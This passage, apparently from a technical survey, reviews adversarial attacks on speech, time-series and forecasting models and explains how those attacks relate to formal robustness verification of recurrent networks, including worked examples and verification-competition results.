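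The table gives word error rates averaged over the four models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic). TransferBreaker, the defence proposed by Nafez and colleagues, trains partly on examples built against the public model.

| Further training | Clean recordings | Under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

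The defence is weaker against an attacker who knows about it and trains a similar model to attack. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, such an attacker raised the defended models' error rates from 17–33% under the original attack to 37–49%.

Whisper also has a weakness that resembles the empty transcripts of 2018. It writes text one token at a time until it produces an end marker. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirms that a single prepared snippet of sound can make it produce that marker too early. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 99.52% for such a muting attack on Whisper-small. Deleting every word gives 100%, so this figure is consistent with almost empty transcripts. After adversarial training, the attack had almost no effect. The same comparison includes PGD and MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM with momentum.

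### Classifying time series

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest early test of attacks on time-series classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They attacked a residual network (ResNet) with nine convolutional layers on all 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series. The test did not include a recurrent network. They built the attacks without using the test labels, which avoids one source of label leaking.

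With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and BIM, its iterated form, reduced it by 56.89%. Adversarial examples built on the ResNet also reduced the accuracy of a second convolutional network, by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM. On 500-step recordings of engine noise, larger values of $\varepsilon$ made FGSM less effective, while BIM brought accuracy close to zero.

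Short series were harder to attack. The shortest, with 24 measurements of electricity demand, needed a budget of about 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that with fewer points, the attacker can make less total change. But length may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in how well separated their classes are, and three simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack.

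The evidence is narrower for recurrent classifiers of sensor data. Deka and colleagues attacked a recurrent classifier of recordings from wearable motion sensors. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) reports attacks on plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and convolutional models, but only on one task, classifying whether a person's eyes are open or closed.

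### Attacking a forecast

A forecast is a number or a series of numbers, so the attacker has no class to flip. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, define the attack by its distance from a reference series $r$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sigma \cdot L\big(f(x+\delta),\, r\big), \qquad \sigma = +1 \text{ (untargeted) or } -1 \text{ (targeted)}.$$

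For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues set $r = a\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$, where $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the original forecast. Setting $a = -1$ and $c = 0$ flips the forecast's sign, while $a = 1$ and $c(\tau) = b\tau$ adds a steady drift.

An untargeted attacker does not know the true future values, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's original forecast as the reference instead. With squared error, the loss at the unaltered input is then zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and FGSM's single step leaves the input unchanged. To avoid this, the attacker can start from a random nearby point, as PGD often does, or replace the loss with a direct goal, such as maximizing the forecast.

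Two studies compare one-step and iterated attacks on recurrent forecasters. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), an LSTM predicts household electricity use. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM raised the root-mean-square error by 127.88%, to 0.1741, and BIM raised it by 165.58%, to 0.2029. Both errors kept growing as $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.25. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020), FGSM gained little from larger budgets on an LSTM and a GRU, while BIM continued to do more damage.

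The 2020 experiments also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models. On power-consumption data, examples built on the LSTM raised the GRU's error by 7.5% with FGSM and 11.2% with BIM. BIM transferred better than FGSM in every pairing reported for the two recurrent models, whereas one-step examples transferred better in Kurakin and colleagues' image experiments.

Newer forecasting systems include foundation models, which train on many kinds of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these models, all built on transformers. They compared 300-step PGD with SimBA, an attack that only queries the model and keeps changes that strengthen the attack. The table shows the range of the relative increase in forecasting error across eight datasets, where 1 means the error doubled.

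| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, a sign that the model's apparent robustness to PGD comes from gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gates that send each input to different parts of the model disrupt the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS round their inputs to discrete values, which also limits access to gradients. An attacker could try ignoring the rounding on the backward pass, an approach that worked for MP3 compression.

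The budgets behind these figures are substantial. Zhang and colleagues average over values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 1 and multiply each by the variance of the input series. If the variance is 1, even the smallest budget lets the attacker move a point by a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying by the variance also makes the size of the budget relative to the data depend on the units. Converting kilowatts to watts multiplies the values by a thousand but the variance by a million, so the same $\varepsilon$ permits changes a thousand times larger relative to the data. Scaling by the standard deviation would avoid this.

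The most recent inputs usually had the largest gradients, as in the recurrence with $w = 0.9$, although these models have no recurrent state. Longer inputs made forecasts without an attack more accurate but gave the attacker more time steps to change. When PGD could alter half of the time steps, extending the input from 128 to 512 steps increased the forecasting error more than sevenfold.

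## Why does a successful attack limit what can be verified?

A model is robust at an input if every allowed change to that input leaves the model's answer correct. A successful attack finds an allowed change that makes the answer wrong, so no valid proof of robustness can exist for that input. Anyone can confirm the error by running the altered input through the model. A failed attack usually doesn't prove robustness, because it has tried only some of the allowed changes. The exceptions are attacks that provably find the worst allowed change, such as FGSM on logistic regression.

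### The inequality

For a test input $x$ with label $y$, let $S(x)$ be the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, including $x$ itself. Now sort the test inputs into three overlapping groups:

- $V$: inputs for which a sound verifier has proved that the model answers $y$ everywhere in $S(x)$.
- $R$: inputs for which the model really does answer $y$ everywhere in $S(x)$.
- $A$: inputs for which the model answers $y$ on $x$ and on every altered input that the attack tried.

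Every input in $V$ is also in $R$, because a sound verifier never declares an input robust when it is not. Every input in $R$ is also in $A$, because everything the attack tried lies in $S(x)$, where the model makes no mistakes. Counting the inputs in each group and dividing by the size of the test set gives

$$\text{verified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

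The smallest harmful change $\rho(x)$ obeys a similar rule. If a proof covers every change of size up to $r$, then no harmful change is that small, so $\rho(x) \ge r$. If an attack finds a harmful change $\delta$, the smallest one can't be larger, so $\rho(x) \le \|\delta\|$. Together,

$$\text{proved radius} \le \rho(x) \le \text{size of the smallest change found}.$$

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) measured both a lower and an upper limit on the smallest per-step change that alters a recurrent network's prediction. For the lower limit, its verifier uses binary search to find the largest budget per time step at which the correct class provably keeps the highest score. For the upper limit, the paper adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack and recorded the largest change it made at any one step. The total change over all steps would also have been an upper limit, but a looser one.

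For text, it is sometimes possible to calculate the true robust accuracy. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines the attacker's options as a list of edits with a maximum number of uses for each. If the attacker may delete up to two of the words "are" and "at" from "They are at school", only four sentences are possible, including the original. Allowing up to two swaps of neighbouring characters in a 100-character text, with no character in more than one swap, gives at most 4,853 texts. A computer can run the model on all of them. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly in every version "exhaustive accuracy", which is the true robust accuracy for that set of edits. They prefer it to accuracy under attack because it does not depend on the choice of attack. With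 more edits per text, there are soon too many combinations to check.

### A test set of 1,000 inputs

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. FGSM breaks 180 of these, and PGD breaks 360, including those 180. A verifier proves that 350 inputs are robust.

| Result | Inputs | Limit on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any attack | 900 | at most 90% |
| Still correct after FGSM | 720 | at most 72% |
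| Still correct after PGD | 540 | at most 54% |
| Proved robust | 350 | at least 35% |
| Undecided | 190 | – |

The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 54%. PGD could not break the 190 undecided inputs, and the verifier could not prove them robust. Some may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and others may be robust but the verifier's method is too coarse to prove it. The size of the gap does not show which is more common.

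Different attacks may break different inputs, so researchers combine several, as AutoAttack does, and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If 10 of FGSM's 180 successes were inputs that PGD had missed, the two attacks together would break 370 inputs. The upper limit would then fall to 53%, even though FGSM is much weaker on its own. The drop can be far larger, since two attacks that break 300 inputs each, with no overlap, leave 60% accuracy separately but 30% together. Verifiers can be combined in the same way, because an input is robust if any sound verifier proves that it is.

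Undecided inputs can make it impossible to rank two models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. I calculated the upper limits in the table by adding the number of timeouts to the number of proofs, assuming that the verifier refuted robustness on every other image.

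| Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher verified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust and just harder to verify.

### A network with two time steps

A very small recurrent network shows how an attack and a proof can both fall short. It reads one number per step and has two hidden units:

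$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad h_0 = 0.$$

Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the two components of $h_t$. After the first step, $a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b_1 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1)$, so only one of them can be positive. After the second,

$$a_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + 9 b_1 + x_2).$$

The margin is $0.6 - a_2$, and the network is wrong if the margin is zero or negative. For the input $(0.1, 0)$, $a_2 = 0.1$ and the margin is 0.5. The attacker may change each number in the input by at most $\varepsilon$.

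At the original input, $b_1$ is zero and stays zero under tiny changes, so the gradient does not depend on the weight 9. The slope of $a_2$ with respect to each input is 1, so FGSM raises both inputs by $\varepsilon$. This gives $a_2 = 0.1 + 2\varepsilon$, which reaches 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

**The true radius.** Lowering $x_1$ below zero turns on $b_1$. With $x_1 = 0.1 - \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$, any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1 gives

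$$a_2 = 9(\varepsilon - 0.1) + \varepsilon = 10\varepsilon - 0.9,$$

which reaches 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Nothing smaller works. While $x_1$ is positive or zero, $a_2$ is at most $0.1 + 2\varepsilon$, and while $x_1$ is negative, it is at most $10\varepsilon - 0.9$. Hence $\rho(x) = 0.15$.

**Interval arithmetic.** This method, a simple kind of bound propagation, calculates a lowest and highest possible value for each unit separately. For $\varepsilon$ above 0.1, the highest value of $a_1$ is $0.1 + \varepsilon$ and the highest value of $b_1$ is $\varepsilon - 0.1$. The method then adds these together, although no single $x_1$ can produce both:

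$$a_2 \le (0.1 + \varepsilon) + 9(\varepsilon - 0.1) + \varepsilon = 11\varepsilon - 0.8.$$

The bound stays below 0.6 when $\varepsilon$ is below $1.4/11 \approx 0.127$. The proved radius is therefore 0.127, while the true radius is 0.15 and the radius found by FGSM is 0.25.

| $\varepsilon$ | $a_2$ reached by FGSM | True maximum of $a_2$ | Interval bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | Proved robust |
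| 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.74 | Undecided, but robust |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.40 | Undecided, but not robust |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.95 | Broken by FGSM |

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PGD with small steps from the original input also fails. It reaches the same point as FGSM, $(0.3, 0.2)$, where the margin is 0.1, and stops there because it is at the edge of the box. Smaller steps don't help, because the loss rises steadily along the whole path to that point.

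A random start can help. The allowed values of $x_1$ run from −0.1 to 0.3, so a quarter of them are negative. From most starts with negative $x_1$, the slope for $x_1$ is −9, and PGD moves to $(-0.1, 0.2)$, where $a_2 = 1.1$. A few fail because $x_2$ is so low that $a_2$ is zero and the gradient vanishes. About 24% of all starts succeed. Ten independent starts would all fail about 7% of the time, and the network would then look robust at a budget well above its true radius.

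### When the two limits can be compared

The inequality is guaranteed only when the attack and the proof use the same model and the same test inputs. Verification is slow, so an experimenter might verify 100 inputs but attack 10,000. If the verifier proves that 57 of the 100 are robust and the attack leaves 54% accuracy on the 10,000, both results could still be correct, because the 57% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

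Selecting the inputs causes a bigger problem, because the results no longer represent the whole test set. One VNN-COMP benchmark of small vision transformers excluded images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, as well as those that a simple verifier could easily prove robust. The share of the remaining images that a tool proves robust is a fair measure of the tool, but it is not the model's verified accuracy.

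The attack and the proof need not cover the same set of changes. An attack that searches only part of $S(x)$ still gives a valid upper limit on robustness, because any success it finds lies in $S(x)$. For example, an attack that changes only one word gives an upper limit on robustness to changes of up to three words. An attack with less knowledge of the model also gives a valid limit, because a proof covers every allowed change however the attacker finds it. A proof over a larger set that contains $S(x)$ gives a valid lower limit for $S(x)$.

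An adversarial example outside $S(x)$ does not limit what can be verified. For sequences, an attack with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ for the whole sequence also limits robustness under a per-step budget of $\varepsilon$. The reverse does not always hold, because the per-step budget allows a larger total change.

The attacker's goal must also be the same in the attack and the proof. A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, so it counts against robustness to any wrong answer. But a proof that the attacker cannot produce one particular wrong class does not rule out the other wrong classes. Ko and colleagues calculate a radius for each wrong class and take the smallest as the untargeted radius.

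### Rounding errors

A verifier must also account for rounding. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but most verification methods reason about exact real numbers. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes to slightly more than 0.6, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ equals the computer's value for 0.6. A classifier that changes its answer when the sum exceeds 0.6 would give different answers depending on the order of addition.

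Verifiers also introduce rounding errors. A verifier can keep the true value between its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This keeps a proof about the exact network valid, but a proof about the deployed network must also account for that network's rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that their competing verifier is floating-point sound when it runs on ordinary processors.

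These errors matter only when the margin is tiny. Ordinary inputs rarely have such small margins, but an attack that minimises the change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where margins are smallest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that produced an error only on some hardware.

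Accepting counterexamples that miss the requirements by a small tolerance would change the property being checked. In the two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.1499$, the highest possible $a_2$ is 0.599, so the input is robust. A tolerance of 0.0001 on each input number raises the budget to 0.15, which allows an adversarial example. A correct proof of robustness and an accepted counterexample would then contradict each other.

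The choice of tolerance had a large effect on the results of the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues scored twice. Under the scoring they label "small tolerance", the number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained incorrect results, while its number of accepted counterexamples did not change. The small-tolerance scoring therefore reclassified claimed proofs as errors, but we cannot tell from the totals alone how many of those proofs were wrong.

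In 2026 the organisers stopped applying any tolerance to the input. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it meets every condition exactly when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If its output misses a condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

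### Estimates that give neither limit

Some robustness scores are neither the result of an attack nor a proof. CLEVER, a widely used example, estimates the smallest harmful change from how steeply the model's scores can vary. Let $g$ be the correct class's lead over another class. In the version that Ko and colleagues adapted for recurrent networks, the score is

$$\min\left\{\frac{g(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t},\; \varepsilon_0\right\},$$

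where $L_t$ is the largest size of the gradient of $g$ with respect to the input at step $t$, anywhere within a budget of $\varepsilon_0$ per step. Changing every step by $\varepsilon$ lowers the lead by at most $\varepsilon \sum_t L_t$. With the exact values of $L_t$, the score would therefore be a valid lower limit on $\rho(x)$. CLEVER, however, estimates these values from gradients at sampled points, and if it underestimates them, the score may be too high.

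The two-step network, whose true radius is 0.15, shows both possibilities. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.25$, the steepest slopes are 9 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the exact calculation gives $0.5/10 = 0.05$, a valid but weak lower limit. If every sample happens to have positive $x_1$ and $a_2$, both slopes appear to be 1 and the score is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, well above the true radius.

That mistaken score also equals the radius found by FGSM, because both calculations miss the same steep region. Agreement between CLEVER and an attack is therefore weak evidence that either is close to the true radius. Ko and colleagues found that CLEVER scores were similar to the distances found by their attack on recurrent networks that classify handwritten digits, but they stress that the scores carry no guarantee.

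Other methods combine search and proof. Zhang and colleagues developed a training method for text that searches over some kinds of edit and calculates bounds for the rest. It can underestimate the worst-case loss because the search may miss the worst edit, or overestimate it because of the bounds. This is acceptable in training, where the estimate only has to guide the model, but it would not support a claim about robustness.

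SobolBox, one of the competition tools, samples a network's outputs and searches around the extremes. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", so they belong with failed attacks, even though the competition records them as claims of proof.

### Attacks as tests of verifiers

If an attack breaks an input that a verifier has "proved" robust, the verifier has a bug, unless the attack and the proof used different models or threat models, or rounding explains the conflict. One confirmed counterexample is enough to establish the bug, but a verifier may still be unsound even if many attacks fail to find one.

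An attack can expose a bug in a verifier even if it doesn't change the model's answer. In the two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, FGSM reaches $a_2 = 0.34$. If a verifier had calculated an upper bound of 0.3 for $a_2$, that bound would be wrong, even though the network still answers correctly. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, does this kind of check by comparing the values in sampled runs of the network with the calculated bounds.

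VNN-COMP relies on counterexamples to settle disagreements between tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, the second tool's claim counts as correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a false proof is not penalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

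Two benchmarks address this weakness. SAT ReLU has 100 tasks, each a logic puzzle with a known answer, encoded as a small network. Half of the puzzles have a solution, which corresponds to a counterexample, and half do not. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find.

The SoundnessBench results show that an attack can fail even when counterexamples exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to calculate bounds, found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 tasks, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, found 45. These counterexamples were designed to evade simple attacks, but a simple attack was enough to find most of the counterexamples in the competition. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 27% as many proofs.

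Several other tools also look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, because finding one quickly makes the slower proof unnecessary. NNV first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, while Agate runs an attack and a proof method in parallel.

The competition's error counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026, and its developer reports that a late bug had corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, including eight on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN had one, also on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had none. That is encouraging, but it only means that nobody caught an error on these tasks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a recurrent network. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output their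 proofs in a checkable form, so that others can check claims of robustness as they already can counterexamples.

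## How is robustness proved for a recurrent network?

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed input, not just the ones an attack tries. Most verifiers for recurrent networks therefore track the whole set of allowed inputs through the network, at each step enclosing all the hidden states it can reach in a simple shape. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the original input is robust. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the points where another class scores at least as high may be ones that no allowed input reaches.

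Exact methods avoid this problem but are slow and apply to fewer networks. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) note that one such method, based on mixed-integer programming, works only for recurrent networks built from ReLUs, which excludes LSTMs.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest shape is the box of ranges that interval arithmetic calculates. Suppose that a layer computes $Wx + b$ and that each input $x_i$ lies within $r_i$ of a central value $c_i$. The outputs then lie between

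$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \quad \text{and} \quad Wc + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. The sigmoid and tanh functions always rise, so the verifier only has to apply them to the two ends of each range. For a product of two units, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their end values. In a recurrent network, it repeats this at every time step and uses the ranges it has just found for $h_{t-1}$ to calculate those for $h_t$.

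This takes little more computation than running the network, but it loses every link between units. Consider two hidden units $p$ and $q$ whose joint state rotates by 45 degrees at each step:

$$p_t = \frac{p_{t-1} - q_{t-1}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q_t = \frac{p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Suppose an attacker can move each starting value by up to $r$. After 20 steps the state has made two and a half full turns, so each unit has its starting value with the sign reversed, still off by at most $r$. Interval arithmetic lets $p$ and $q$ take their worst values independently at every step, which multiplies the range by $\sqrt{2}$ each time. Even though the network contains no curved functions, the computed range after 20 steps is $\pm 1{,}024r$.

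### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Ko and colleagues keep the links between units in their verifier, POPQORN, by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of its inputs. Write $s_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b$ for the total inputs to the hidden units at step $t$, so that $h_t = \tanh(s_t)$. If the total input $s$ to one unit must lie between $l$ and $u$, the verifier chooses two lines that enclose the curve over that range:

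$$\alpha_L s + \beta_L \;\le\; \tanh(s) \;\le\; \alpha_U s + \beta_U.$$

To find an upper limit on a class's score, the verifier starts at the last time step. It replaces each hidden unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The score now has an upper limit that is linear in $s_T$, and therefore linear in $h_{T-1}$ and $x_T$. The verifier keeps the term for $x_T$ and treats $h_{T-1}$ in the same way, and so on back to the first step. What remains is a constant and one vector of coefficients per time step:

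$$\text{score} \le C + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \cdot x_t.$$

The largest value of this expression follows from a formula. If the attacker may change each $x_t$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, and $\bar{x}_t$ is the original input, then

$$\text{score} \le C + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \cdot \bar{x}_t + \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_t \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $q$-norm is the dual norm, which for an $L_\infty$ budget is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The predicted rise in loss for an FGSM step has the same form, but FGSM's linear function only approximates the loss near one point, whereas the verifier's linear function is an upper bound on the score throughout the allowed set.

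The enclosing lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must find these ranges first. It runs the same backward substitution for the hidden units at step 1, then for those at step 2, and so on. With the output included, a sequence of $T$ steps requires $T(T+1)/2$ substitutions through a step, or 10 for four steps and 1,035 for 45.

POPQORN certifies an input as robust if the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other score. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, instead calculates a lower limit on the difference between the correct class's score and each other score, which can prove robustness when separate limits can't. For example, if the correct class's score is $h + 0.2$ and the only other score is $h$, with $h$ anywhere between 0 and 1, the lower limit on the correct class's score is 0.2 and the upper limit on the other is 1. Those limits don't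 prove robustness, but the difference does because it is always 0.2.

### Linear bounds on the two-step network

The two-step ReLU network from the previous section gives a wrong answer when $a_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + 9b_1 + x_2)$ reaches 0.6, where $a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b_1 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1)$. With the original input $(0.1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.14$, $x_1$ lies between −0.04 and 0.24. The best upper line for a ReLU joins the two ends of its graph over the range, which gives

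$$a_1 \le 0.857x_1 + 0.034, \qquad b_1 \le -0.143x_1 + 0.034.$$

Substituting both lines gives

$$a_1 + 9b_1 + x_2 \le 0.343 - 0.429x_1 + x_2.$$

At the original input, the right-hand side is 0.30. The absolute coefficients sum to 1.429, so the attacker can raise the right-hand side by at most $0.14 \times 1.429 = 0.20$. The limit on $a_2$ is therefore 0.50, which is also its true maximum, while interval arithmetic gives 0.74. The lines rule out the impossible combination of $a_1 = 0.24$ and $b_1 = 0.04$ because the expressions for $a_1$ and $b_1$ both still contain $x_1$.

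For any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit equal to the larger of $0.1 + 2\varepsilon$ and $10\varepsilon - 0.9$. This limit reaches 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, so linear bounds prove robustness up to the true radius of 0.15, while interval bounds prove it only up to 0.127. The linear bounds are exact here because $a_1$ and $b_1$ both have positive weights and the worst input lies at an end of the range of $x_1$, where the lines touch the ReLUs. In a larger network they are usually not exact.

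### Why gates need planes

At every step, each LSTM unit computes three products in which both factors depend on the input: the forget gate times the old memory, the input gate times the candidate, and the output gate times the tanh of the new memory. If the verifier bounded each factor between two linear functions and multiplied those bounds, the result would be quadratic, and backward substitution works only with linear functions.

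POPQORN therefore encloses the whole product between two planes. For a gate with total input $x$ and a memory value $y$, it needs coefficients such that

$$A_L x + B_L y + C_L \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_U x + B_U y + C_U$$

for every $x$ and $y$ in their ranges. The product $\sigma(x)\,y$ needs planes of the same kind. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, so that the gate lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic places $\sigma(x)\,y$ between −0.73 and 0.73, whatever the value of $y$. The planes $0.5y - 0.23$ and $0.5y + 0.23$ also enclose the product (with the constants rounded), but they are only 0.46 apart and preserve the link to $y$.

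The surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, and no simple formula gives the best planes. POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent, separately for each product. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 time steps has up to 1,344 products, each needing an upper and a lower plane. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues took about four hours to verify 1,000 inputs for LSTMs with four time steps, and a day for those with 14.

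### Zonotopes and attacks on several steps

Cert-RNN, which Tianyu Du and colleagues introduced in 2021, works forwards with zonotopes. A zonotope describes all the units at once as a centre plus a sum of error terms,

$$\alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1,$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is a vector with one entry per unit. Two units that depend on the same input share an error term, so their link survives. Matrix multiplication and addition are exact. For tanh, Cert-RNN encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds a new error term to cover the gap between them. On the two-step network, zonotopes give the same limit of 0.50 as backward substitution.

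Zhang, Du and colleagues (*RNN-Guard*, 2023) extend this method by carrying two zonotopes through the network, a main one and a supporting one. The true state must lie in both, so for each unit the verifier can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. They report that this verified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as an ordinary zonotope, in about the same running time.

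Zhang and colleagues designed RNN-Guard for attackers who may change every time step at once, and they rightly warn that a proof for one changed step does not cover this case. In the two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.16$, changing only $x_1$ can raise $a_2$ to at most 0.54, and changing only $x_2$ can raise it to 0.26, but changing both can raise it to 0.70 and produce an error. POPQORN's formulas already allowed a change of up to $\varepsilon$ at every step, and Ryou and colleagues verified inputs that an attacker could change at all steps. Zhang and colleagues' claim that earlier verifiers considered only attacks on a single step is therefore incorrect.

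### Finding planes by linear programming

Prover replaces POPQORN's gradient descent with a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. To find a lower plane, it samples 100 points from the ranges of $x$ and $y$ and looks for the plane that lies as close as possible to the surface while staying below it at every sample:

$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \big(\sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i) - (A x_i + B y_i + C)\big).$$

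The surface may still dip below this plane between the samples, which would make the limits invalid. Prover therefore calculates the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation can occur only at a corner of the rectangle of allowed values, or where the gap between the surface and the plane has zero slope along an edge or in the interior. Finding the interior points requires solving a fourth-degree equation for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, while $\sigma(x)\,y$ has no interior points to check.

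Ryou and colleagues compared the running times of POPQORN and Prover on an LSTM with 32 units that read each handwritten digit in seven slices. For changes to the first slice, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image and Prover took 65 seconds. Prover also proved larger radii for every slice, though the comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was slow.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) introduced DeepPrism, which changes what the linear program minimises. Its new objective has two terms. The first is the distance between the two planes at the centre of the rectangle, and the second adds up how far each plane rises or falls from its centre to its four corners. After trying many weightings, Lin and colleagues gave the first term a weight of 0.674 and the second 0.326.

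Choosing the upper and lower planes together cannot explain why DeepPrism is more precise, as has been claimed. Each term of the objective and each constraint can be split into a part for each plane, so solving two separate programs would give equally good planes. Minimising the distance at the centre is not a new goal either. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre, so Prover minimises the same distance when it uses enough samples.

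The penalty on steep planes is probably the important change. A steep plane turns a small uncertainty in $x$ or $y$ into a large one in the product, and in a recurrent network that uncertainty includes the errors from all earlier steps. A flatter plane may fit the surface slightly worse but still give a better final limit.

### Choosing planes for the final margin

The plane that fits one unit best may not give the tightest bound for the network. In the two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.14$, the constant 0 and the sloping line $-0.143x_1$ are both valid lower bounds for $b_1$. The constant fits better, with less area between it and the curve. It also gives the tighter upper limit on $a_1 - b_1$, 0.24 (the true maximum) compared with 0.27 for the sloping line. But for $a_1 - b_1 - x_1$, which is always zero, the sloping line gives the tighter upper limit, 0.034 compared with 0.040.

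Prover's second stage therefore adjusts the planes to suit the final margin. It divides the rectangle into four triangles along its diagonals, then runs the linear program once on samples from the whole rectangle and once on samples from each triangle. Each of the five resulting planes, after any necessary shift, is valid over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so Prover uses gradient descent to find the weights that give the highest lower bound on the margin.

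Prover and PGD both follow gradients, but PGD searches for an input that lowers the margin, while Prover searches for a better proof. Stopping Prover's search early can leave the input undecided, but it never makes the result wrong.

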